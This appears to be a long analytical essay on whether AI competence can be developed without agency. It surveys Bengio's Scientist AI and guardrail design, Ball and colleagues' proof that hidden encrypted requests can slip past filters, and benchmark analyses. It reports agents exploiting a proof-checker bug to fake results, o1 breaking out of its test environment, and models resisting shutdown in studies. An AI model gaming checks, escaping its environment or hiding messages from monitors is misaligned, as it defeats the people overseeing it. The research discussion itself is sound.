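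Groups of systems can also behave in ways that nobody assigned. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof-checking software that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on other unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Every agent had a narrow task and an automatic checker, the kind of boundary Drexler relies on, but these didn't prevent the cheating. Drexler argues that developers can prevent collusion by using varied systems and restricting what they tell each other. The agents in the experiment could share what they found, so it doesn't test that remedy.

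### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped invent modern deep learning, wants to remove goals from the model itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain observations. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and outputs the probability that the answer is true.

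The world model gives each theory T a weight based on the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T)

L(T) is the length of the theory in bits, and P(D | T) is the probability of seeing the data if the theory is true. Simple theories that fit the data get the most weight. Ten extra bits cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024 unless they improve the fit. The inference machine averages the predictions of all the theories according to their weights. Suppose two theories of a chemical reaction have weights of 60% and 40%. If the first gives a 1% chance of an explosion and the second gives 50%, the machine's estimate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 21%. A system that adopted only the likelier theory would report 1%.

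There are too many theories to list, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues would train it largely on examples that the world model generates, much as AlphaGo became superhuman by playing games that it generated from the rules of Go. They acknowledge that researchers have tried the necessary methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models to write out.

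The Scientist AI would also treat "someone wrote that X" as an observation, and the truth of X as one of several possible reasons why they wrote it. A language model, by contrast, learns in pretraining what people write, including their lies and mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues hold that agency rests on three pillars:

- Affordances are the actions available to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has almost none.
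- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, other things being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, including by reasoning.

They argue that a system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. They keep intelligence and restrict both of the others for extra safety. The Scientist AI can only report probabilities, which leaves it few affordances. To prevent goal-directedness, they propose training it on a fixed set of data, so that no event in the world can reward it for an answer, and giving it no memory from one question to the next.

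They also want every question to have exactly one correct probability. If publishing an election forecast could change the result, several forecasts might each come true, and the system would in effect choose the winner. To avoid this, a user can ask for the probability in an imagined world where nobody reads the answer. This resembles Armstrong and O'Rorke's method, except that the question itself specifies that nobody reads the answer.

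The Scientist AI could also help to choose experiments, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers still mostly do themselves. An experiment is informative to the extent that the leading theories predict different results. The system would favour the experiments most likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, and people would carry them out. Bengio and colleagues note that a search for informative experiments could turn up ways to tamper with the source of the information, so they would exclude such options from the questions they ask the system.

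### What LawZero has reported

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero on 3 June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. It began with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

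LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical safety argument for the part of its system that estimates probabilities, now called the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases this argument on a condition called consequence invariance, which means that training never selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. A language model rewarded for replies that people like fails this condition. So would a Predictor whose developer kept whichever version customers preferred, and a company selling one would find it hard not to choose versions this way.

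In this design, separate software that people can inspect takes any actions. It sends questions to the Predictor and has it estimate how likely each answer is to cause harm. The software withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1−p)), by more than a set limit compared with staying silent. Raising the probability of harm from 1% to 3% increases the log-odds by about 1.1, so a limit of 1 would block that answer. The same limit would allow an answer that raised the probability from 50% to 60%, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.4, so an operator would probably want to limit the total risk as well.

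The proof bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. To get a harmful plan past the check, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If the plan needed 50 answers that all underestimated the danger, and each answer was independently equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of this happening by accident would be about one in a quadrillion. A neural network's errors often share a cause, so the real chance could be much higher. The bound holds only if dangerous Predictors are rare among the networks from which training might start, as Bengio and colleagues argue, and if training doesn't steer towards them, as they assume.

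The bound covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or hazards that the training data gives no reason to expect. Bengio and colleagues also give requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the step that turns raw text into records of who claimed what. Without that algorithm, nobody can train the Predictor that the theorem describes, so there are no scores to show whether it would be as competent as a language model of the same size.

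In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and testing core components at scale. In an interview later that year for CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said he wanted companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems. For now, LawZero has a design and a partial proof, but no working system that could replace them.

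The loop objection applies here as well, and Bengio and colleagues conceded it in 2025. A program could list twenty possible actions, query the system for the probability that each would achieve the user's goal, carry out the most promising one and repeat. They state in their 2026 paper that its guarantees don't rule out using the Predictor inside an agent. They propose putting another copy of the Scientist AI in the loop to block dangerous steps, and relying on law and treaties to deal with people who remove it. Their proposal therefore separates competence mostly from volition. Users can still have long projects done, but the goal appears in code that someone can read.

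### A theorem about judgment

Bengio's guardrail has to judge another system's work from outside. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove limits on such outside checks. Their main theorem concerns filters that screen requests before they reach a language model. For any generator of varied, innocent requests, they show how to construct a model and a set of harmful requests such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful requests from the innocent ones.

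The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a predictable amount of time unless you are its creator, who can solve it at once. The solver starts with a number r, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the result is 16. The ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide that exponent by 6 × 10, keep the remainder, 4, and calculate 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use an enormous n and as many squarings as the creator likes.

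An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to such a puzzle as the key, and then disguises the result as ordinary text. A language model writes by using random numbers to pick among likely words. A well-encrypted message looks just like random numbers, so the attacker uses it to pick the words instead, and the resulting text reads normally. The constructed model recovers the encrypted message from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A fast filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the text from an innocent question.

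Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, and it holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. To prove it, they construct a model and a definition of harm under which an answer is harmful because of a message hidden in it.

All of these results depend on cryptographic assumptions that experts widely accept but have not proved, and they show only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues say that the models may behave in contrived ways, but add that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, such as the flaw that let thieves take more than $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016. The proofs do not show that the models companies now sell hide messages like this, or that a filter would miss most ordinary harmful requests.

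The title's claim about intelligence and judgment is also narrower than it sounds. In the theorems, an untrusted model has the intelligence, and a filter with no access to the model's internals has the judgment. A model that pursues no goals could have both intelligence and judgment. Ball and colleagues also suggest that agency is sometimes necessary, because carrying out an action may be the only way to find out whether it is harmful. Some actions do have to be tested this way, but a person can carry out the test and report the result, as Bengio and colleagues intend for experiments.

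Their practical objection is stronger. Bengio accepts that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if a trustworthy system that capable exists. One reason is that other people will build such agents anyway, and somebody will have to monitor them. But a company that wanted both safety and an agent could put the trustworthy system in a loop, which would bring back the agency that the Scientist AI leaves out.

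### Aguirre's three ingredients

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, based a proposal for regulation on this separation. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that developers should build systems with one or two of these but not all three. AlphaFold is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car has considerable autonomy but can only drive. An expert chatbot that waits for questions is both general and intelligent.

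Aguirre wanted makers of systems in the overlap to face strict liability, so that they would pay for harm even if they had taken care. He also proposed hard limits of 10^27 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations a second to run it. Officials can count operations but have no agreed way to measure autonomy or intelligence. Bengio and colleagues also think society might be able to operate narrow agents safely as long as their abilities stay limited.

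As in OpenAI's Charter, autonomy could mean permission or skill. If it means permission, a short program could move the expert chatbot into the overlap, and its owner could add one without the maker knowing. If it means skill, the overlap is harder to reach, because a developer could withhold the reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks that makes a model reliable over long projects, and a user would need a lot of computing power to add it. A limit on training would help to enforce that version. As of late 2026, it would also require companies to give up an ability their leading general models already have, which is completing tasks that take a person about a week.

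### Google DeepMind on whether AGI must be agentic

Genewein and colleagues argue that AGI does not have to be "agentic", since high-level cognitive capability can in theory be separated from agency. Their examples are oracles, the Scientist AI, and "myopic" systems, which optimise only for immediate results and so have less reason to acquire resources or resist shutdown. They warn that the safety problems of oracles would remain.

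This answer is hard to reconcile with the report's earlier account of AGI. There, AGI means roughly the ability of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and it is tied to a measure by Legg and Hutter, who both worked on the report, that makes goal pursuit part of intelligence. An oracle could score on that measure only through its text output, and many of the tasks would require it to act on what happened after its last answer.

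Genewein and colleagues nevertheless expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents. They argue that human feedback is slow and expensive, so an organisation with a highly capable oracle has a strong motive to stop asking people to approve each step.

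## Arguments that high competence cannot do without agency

Tool AI, Drexler's services and the Scientist AI would all fail if a system could become highly competent only by becoming an agent. Several researchers think this is the case, and they argue from the definition of intelligence, how systems learn, what long tasks require, and a theorem about agents.

### Intelligence defined as achieving goals

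Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at a single sentence. Intelligence, they wrote, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For anyone who accepts that sentence, a system that can't achieve goals has no intelligence, so competence without agency is ruled out from the start. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

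Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. A reward is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent is doing.
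- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned half the possible reward in the two simple environments and none in the complex one would score about 0.078. A specialist that earned all the reward in the complex environment and none elsewhere would score about 0.001. For this reason Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have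 led to reward.

Many of the environments reward planning. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, which earns a small reward every turn, or climb, which earns nothing on that turn and a much larger reward on the next. Over two turns, climbing earns more than five times as much as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs.

However, answering a question also fits the framework. The question is the observation, the answer is the action, and the reward is 1 if the answer is right. A system that only answers questions therefore gets some credit, and its gap behind an agent depends on how much weight the formula gives to environments like the slide. Nobody can calculate this gap exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*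 (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the principle behind the weights, Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who gave most of the weight to exam questions would rank a good question-answerer near the top.

Legg and Hutter considered a 1921 definition that equated intelligence with the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge someone possesses. They asked whether a library would then be intelligent, and replied that knowledge has to be usable for some purpose. They granted that something with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but said its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. A chatbot is a harder case than a library, because it applies its knowledge to questions nobody has asked before, and its users can observe this and benefit from it. If answering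 counts as the chatbot's objective, then almost any useful software has an objective, and requiring one no longer distinguishes a system that answers a question about food law from one that runs a whole conference.

The formula doesn't require volition, since the rewards come from the environment. Forecasters who want to know when AI will match skilled people on tasks that people set can define "intelligence" differently without any loss.

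### Learning by acting

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools both in the market and at learning.

The market argument relies on Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a person's approval takes half the time of every decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. The person may eventually make the results worse as well. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

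Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the market pressure to continue. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also expects the usefulness of agentic systems to push companies towards them. This is a good reason to think that companies will want agents, but customers can want something for years before anyone can build it. The market argument therefore supports a short gap between competence and agency more than no gap.

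The learning argument goes further and holds that even a system meant only to answer questions would answer them better if it could act. Suppose a chemist wants to find a plastic's melting point to the nearest degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the sample melted. Testing random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand samples. A chemist who starts at 500 degrees and halves the remaining range after each result needs about ten. Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern and extends the point to choosing training examples, running experiments, and deciding how long to compute.

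The essay also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. Gwern notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Agents may also be harder to build and need much more computing to train. The proof compares the best possible systems of each kind, so a company with a fixed budget might still get a more competent system by spending all of it on prediction.

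Another weakness is that the essay defines action so broadly that it includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network weights some parts of its input more than others, and the automatic adjustment of settings during training. GPT-4 used attention for every word it wrote and still had a time horizon of only a few minutes. Choosing data and experiments is closer to what forecasters mean by agency, but the system that chooses doesn't have to be the system that people use. One program can select the training examples for a model that never selects anything itself, and people can carry out the experiments that a predictor recommends, as in the Scientist AI proposal.

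Pretraining is the most important counterexample, since it gave models broad competence from a fixed collection of text. Gwern's partial answer is that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work don't show what happens after one. A model that learns only from these records breaks down in unfamiliar situations, and collecting more of them helps very little. Acting can add what the records lack. AlphaGo reached only a professional level by training on human games, then improved by playing against itself. The argument that competence requires agency is thus strongest for competence beyond what people have already written down, and much weaker for matching skilled people, whose knowledge is already in textbooks.

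Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, base a similar argument on evolution. They point out that even a sponge larva, which has only a precursor to a nervous system, can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef. An agent acts on an expectation that the result can prove wrong, so every action is also an experiment. In their account, organisms that learned this way could solve more kinds of problems, and intelligence and agency evolved together. They add that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, became better at chess and Go as its developers removed human input.

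Animals, however, had to learn from their own actions or inherit the results of their ancestors' successes, whereas a language model starts with a written record of what billions of people tried and what happened. Producing that record took agency, but the people who wrote it supplied that agency. AlphaFold is superhuman at its task, yet Chai and Railton themselves don't count it as an agent because it only makes predictions. Their evidence shows that acting is a very good way to become intelligent, but not that a system can't reach human-level competence by learning from people who acted.

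### What long tasks require

In his 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a system that reliably finishes long tasks must keep returning to the same target whatever goes wrong. He reasons that obstacles keep disrupting long plans, so a system that switched to a new target each time would rarely reach its original one.

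Soares thinks the link between completing long tasks and wanting things is almost a tautology. He means wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about what the system feels. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably say it had a goal.

What Soares calls wanting is nearly the same as agency. Anyone who expects AI to organise a month-long conference should also expect it to want things in this sense. A reviewer of Soares's post called the connection a duality, because an investor who complains that AI can't run a company and a safety researcher who is relieved that AI doesn't pursue long-term goals are making the same observation.

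The premise has some experimental support. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested models on simple exercises meant to isolate skills such as persistence and adaptability, then compared the results with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. This result is preliminary, and newer models tend to be better at everything, which would produce a high correlation even if adaptability didn't help with software work.

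Soares's argument applies only to long tasks. A system could match lawyers, chemists and translators on every job that takes an hour without having to recover from setbacks over many days. If most valuable expertise can be divided into jobs of that length, his argument does not rule out broad competence without agency.

It also leaves open which part of a system has to do the wanting. In a loop like AutoGPT's, the target could be a line of text the user typed, and the model would only have to choose each next step, though the system as a whole would still have agency. Similarly, an employee who thinks only about today's work can contribute to a ten-year project if a manager sets the right task each morning.

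Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target a system ends up pursuing may not be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected people for having surviving descendants, but people wanted good meals, warmth and friends, and later invented birth control. If the same happened to AI, a highly capable agent could have goals that nobody chose. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so developers can't get docile tools just by wishing for them. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

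In tests during 2026, AI agents likewise took actions that nobody had requested. Unrequested actions don't by themselves show volition, because people rarely list every step toward a goal, and an agent has to fill in the rest. A taxi passenger names a destination, and the driver decides to avoid a blocked road. Breaking out of a test environment is much worse than taking a detour, but the model may have done it to finish the assigned task. To show volition, researchers would have to find a system pursuing an end that neither its task nor its prompt supplied.

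### How strong the evidence for agency is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could make AI hard to control, including agency. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and produced results that would apply outside the experiment, and a majority vote decided each rating.

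Three of the studies concerned agency. Two came from METR and found that models could complete technical tasks on their own. The third, by Lynch and colleagues, observed models in simulated settings that resembled real deployment. Uuk and colleagues rated the case for agency "weakly plausible", their label for supporting evidence with significant flaws. They found support in these studies for agency in narrow domains, mainly programming and other technical work, but no evidence that it carried over to very different fields without further training or instruction.

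They were similarly cautious about two studies in which models appeared to protect themselves from shutdown or from changes to their values. Both studies placed models in artificial crises and drew attention to the goal at stake, and one made a harmful action the only way to preserve that goal. Role-playing and following instructions could therefore explain the behaviour.

The review counts somewhat against the idea that competence always brings agency. The models it covers already had very broad knowledge, and if this had required general agency, we would expect them to show clear signs of agency outside programming. But "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the studies and doesn't mean that agency is unlikely. Uuk and colleagues also covered systems only up to mid-2025. METR has since measured far longer time horizons, but still mostly on software tasks, so the newer results show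 more clearly that agency has grown within software than that it has spread to other areas.

### Consistent preferences

Another argument that high competence implies having goals comes from decision theory. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pence poorer. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency acts as if maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. A highly competent system would presumably avoid losing money through such swaps, so it would have consistent preferences, act as if it maximised utility and, according to the argument, therefore pursue a goal.

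The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed in 2018 why the last step fails. Any system counts as a perfect utility maximiser if we assign a utility of 1 to every possible history in which it does exactly what it actually does, and 0 to all other histories. This includes a chatbot that answers one question and stops, and a robot that only twitches. Since every possible behaviour qualifies, we cannot infer from this whether a system will steer the world towards some outcome. Karnofsky made the same point about Google Maps in a passage that Gwern quotes. He wrote that one could fit a utility function to its actions, "as to any set of actions", but that it has no single quantity that it tries to maximise.

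The argument is stronger if the preferences have to be about outcomes, such as how much money the system has at the end, rather than about the system's own conduct. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might well produce such preferences, because it rewards outcomes. But then the reason to expect goals is the training method, and a company could choose a different one.

### General intelligence as all or nothing

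Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2023 that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compared it to Turing completeness, the ability to run any possible program given enough time and memory. A Turing-complete system can imitate every other computer, while one that falls just short can't. In his view, people have a similar property because they can keep inventing new concepts to understand whatever they meet, from chess strategy to quantum mechanics.

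Ruthenis thinks that any agent in a world too large to fit in its mind needs this ability, since it can't know in advance which concepts will be useful. He also thinks the ability is inseparable from having goals, because every step of general reasoning aims at some outcome. Reasoning without an objective would be like running a search with an empty search box. If he is right, any AI as creative as a great scientist would also be good at pursuing goals.

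Ruthenis's premise about reasoning is weaker than the conclusion he draws from it. He says that general intelligence can work towards any objective it receives, and doesn't require it to have a fixed goal. A question is such an objective, so an oracle that reasoned brilliantly to answer each question, and then stopped, would meet his condition without running any long project.

The analogy with computers also has a problem, because some extremely simple systems are Turing complete. If general intelligence resembled Turing completeness, AI might have passed the threshold decades ago and improved gradually since. METR's time horizons grew from minutes to hours over several generations of models, which looks more like gradual improvement than a sudden jump. Ruthenis could reply that general intelligence may form inside a model well before it affects test results, because he expects a weak version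 to be almost impossible to distinguish from a very capable system that lacks it. But if test results can't reveal the threshold until a system is far past it, they can't be much evidence that it exists.

### What a competent agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, gives the most rigorous result. It proves that if a system can fully observe its environment, and its performance on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals never falls too far short of the best possible, it must have learned an accurate model of how the environment responds to its actions. Someone could recover that model knowing only which actions the system chose for which goals.

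For example, a warehouse robot's choices can reveal its model of a sticky door that opens on 80% of pushes. You give the robot two ways to succeed. If it presses a red button first, the door must then open at most seven times in ten pushes. If it presses a green button, the door must open more than seven times. The chance of more than seven openings is about 68%, so a competent robot presses green. If you raise the dividing line to eight, the chance of exceeding it is only about 38%, so the robot presses red. The point at which it switches shows that it expects roughly eight openings in ten, although you never asked it for a prediction. Similar choices about other doors, lifts and forklifts would reveal the rest of what it knows about the warehouse.

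The theorem assumes an agent that sees its whole environment and performs well on a very wide range of goals, which no current system does in ordinary life. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. It also requires less generality, since the agent needs to handle only goals made up of two subgoals.

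The theorem establishes that capable general agents need knowledge, but it doesn't answer the question that matters for separate development, which is whether knowledge needs agency. *General agents contain world models* compares its result with two older methods. The first, planning, uses a world model and a goal to work out what to do. The second uses a world model and someone's behaviour to infer that person's goal. Richens and colleagues use the goal and the behaviour to recover the world model. Each method needs two of the three to find the remaining one, so a world model alone determines neither a goal nor a way of behaving.

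Systems with a world model and no goal are also easy to find. A weather simulation can predict rain, and a video model can correctly predict how a glass will shatter, without either acting on the prediction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also apply the term "world model" to learned simulators and video-generation models.

Agency may therefore require competence even though competence does not require agency. An agent needs that competence only in the environments where it is good at reaching goals. A warehouse robot has to know about doors and forklifts but not contract law, while an agent that could organise any conference would need to predict how venues, caterers and guests behave. Language models acquired broad competence before agency, which fits this one-way dependence. A broadly competent model may already have much of the knowledge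 that a general agent needs, so a developer would mainly have to add a goal and a reliable way to plan and recover from mistakes.

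## What test scores show about whether the two improve together

New language models usually beat older ones on nearly every benchmark, the standard tests that companies use to compare models. Competence and agency may be rising together because they share a cause, or because companies are working on both at once. Either explanation would produce similar benchmark scores, so telling them apart requires statistical analysis.

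### One component with half the variance

Principal component analysis condenses a large table into a few numbers per row. Suppose a table lists the height, arm length and shoe size of a thousand adults. The three measurements mostly rise and fall together, so one weighted sum of them, which we could call body size, captures most of the differences between people. The method finds the weights that capture as much of the variation as possible. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with body size, that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. With AI, each row is a model and each column is a benchmark.

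Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, applies this method to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks into one number per model. The largest component, which Epoch AI calls general capability, accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems.

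The next largest component was only borderline significant, meaning it was barely larger than the components found in random numbers. It had high positive weights on four agentic tests, including The Agent Company (0.42), where a model does office work at a simulated firm, and OSWorld (0.35), where it operates a computer. It had negative weights on two vision tests and on FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26), a set of research-level mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

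The negative weight of −0.26 means only that Claude models did worse at hard mathematics than their general level would suggest. It doesn't mean that agentic training damaged their mathematics. Every weight in the general component is positive, so any component uncorrelated with it must have both positive and negative weights.

Twelve benchmarks make up 80% of the general component's weight, and none of the four agentic tests that stand out in Claudiness is among them. Agentic skill may therefore have been partly separate from whatever the general component captures. But many models had never been run on many of the tests, and Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. If the agentic tests had more gaps than the others, the estimates could explain their low weights.

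### One shared ability or many bought separately

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only improve the model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and companies pay to develop them.

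The history of AI has examples of both narrow and broad competence. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could not do anything else. Early language models learned from fairly unselected web text and overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because a company that concentrated on one kind of skill got a model with uneven abilities. It thinks the large sums companies spend on specialised reinforcement learning environments might be better evidence. If training on one kind of task improved all the others, companies would have less reason to buy so many environments. But they could still be buying many even if each one also helps with other tasks.

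If one ability governs everything, a company can't build an expert that stays bad at long projects, because whatever makes it a better expert also makes it a better agent. If the abilities are independent, a company could develop expertise without agency. Agency would then arrive only as fast as somebody funded work on it, and the forecaster Ege Erdil expects AI to take much longer to master agentic tasks than it took to acquire knowledge.

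Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have never practised. The scores would follow general capability in the deep world but not in the contingent world. Outsiders can't easily run this test, because they don't know what the models practised in training. Epoch AI also suspects that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would bias the sample towards exceptions.

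Broad progress on ordinary work also doesn't settle whether competence and agency improve together. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings of AI's results on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The study found that AI improves continuously across many tasks at once and seldom leaps ahead on a narrow group. A single ability behind all these tasks would produce this pattern, but so would companies training their models on all the kinds of work their customers do.

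### Abilities that rise with the calendar

Epoch AI also compared 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in exactly the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. So a model's rank on one test predicts its rank on a test in a different category nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another test in the same category.

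Two unrelated abilities will look correlated if both rise with release date, so these figures are weaker evidence for a shared ability than they seem. For example, suppose a company releases one model a year. One team improves the models' knowledge of law, and a separate team, using separate data, improves their ability to solve mazes. Each skill gains ten points a year on average, with some random variation.

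| Model | Law score | Maze score | Law, against its trend | Mazes, against their trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 43 | 9 | +3 | −1 |
| 2024 | 47 | 23 | −3 | +3 |
| 2025 | 57 | 27 | −3 | −3 |
| 2026 | 73 | 41 | +3 | +1 |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is 1, and the ordinary correlation between the scores is 0.95. The last two columns subtract the ten points a year, and their correlation is exactly zero. Knowing that the 2024 model was weak at law for its time therefore doesn't help predict whether it was strong or weak at mazes for its time.

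Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, noting that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Its categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so even the 0.68 correlation is not between competence and agency.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removes the effect of release date, much as the table does. It uses a method from intelligence research, where one component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores on different mental tests. Krakauer took 19 models with complete scores on five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores. He then fitted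 a straight line to each test's scores by release date and repeated the analysis on each model's distance from the lines. One component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation.

If the abilities had been as unrelated as law and mazes in the example, no dominant component should have remained. The 77% therefore suggests that the skills behind broad competence have something in common besides the date. That shared factor could be training spending, because a company that spends more on training will probably outscore its rivals from the same year on every test.

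Krakauer also found that the common component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% among those from the next six months, which he attributes to companies specialising. With seven models in each group, this is only suggestive. He also argues that specialisation involves trade-offs, because after he removed the common component, most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. This argument is much weaker. The common component is almost the plain average of the five scores, so a model's five distances from that average must add up to about zero. If some are positive, others must be negative, and with five tests this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

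None of the five tests was agentic. Only about a fifth of Krakauer's models had a score for SWE-bench Verified, the closest his data had to a test of agency, so he left it out of the main analysis. His results support treating broad competence as one thing, but they can't show whether agency is part of it.

### A separate axis for agentic tests

A statistical model from September 2026 extended Epoch AI's index from one ability to four and placed people on the same scales. It treats each benchmark as drawing on several abilities, with weights for how much each one counts. The four axes, named after the tests that depend on them most, are fluid intelligence, which covers abstract puzzles; scientific knowledge and reasoning; agentic capabilities; and a "legacy" axis of older question-and-answer tests. The agentic axis covers tests in which a model works through a long task, including SWE-Bench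 Pro, a set of difficult software problems, and the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects.

The best models had passed every human group in the data, including committees of experts, on the science axis, but were only about level with a skilled generalist on the agentic axis. This is the clearest statistical sign that broad competence arrived ahead of agency. The four-axis version also predicted held-out scores far better than a single index did.

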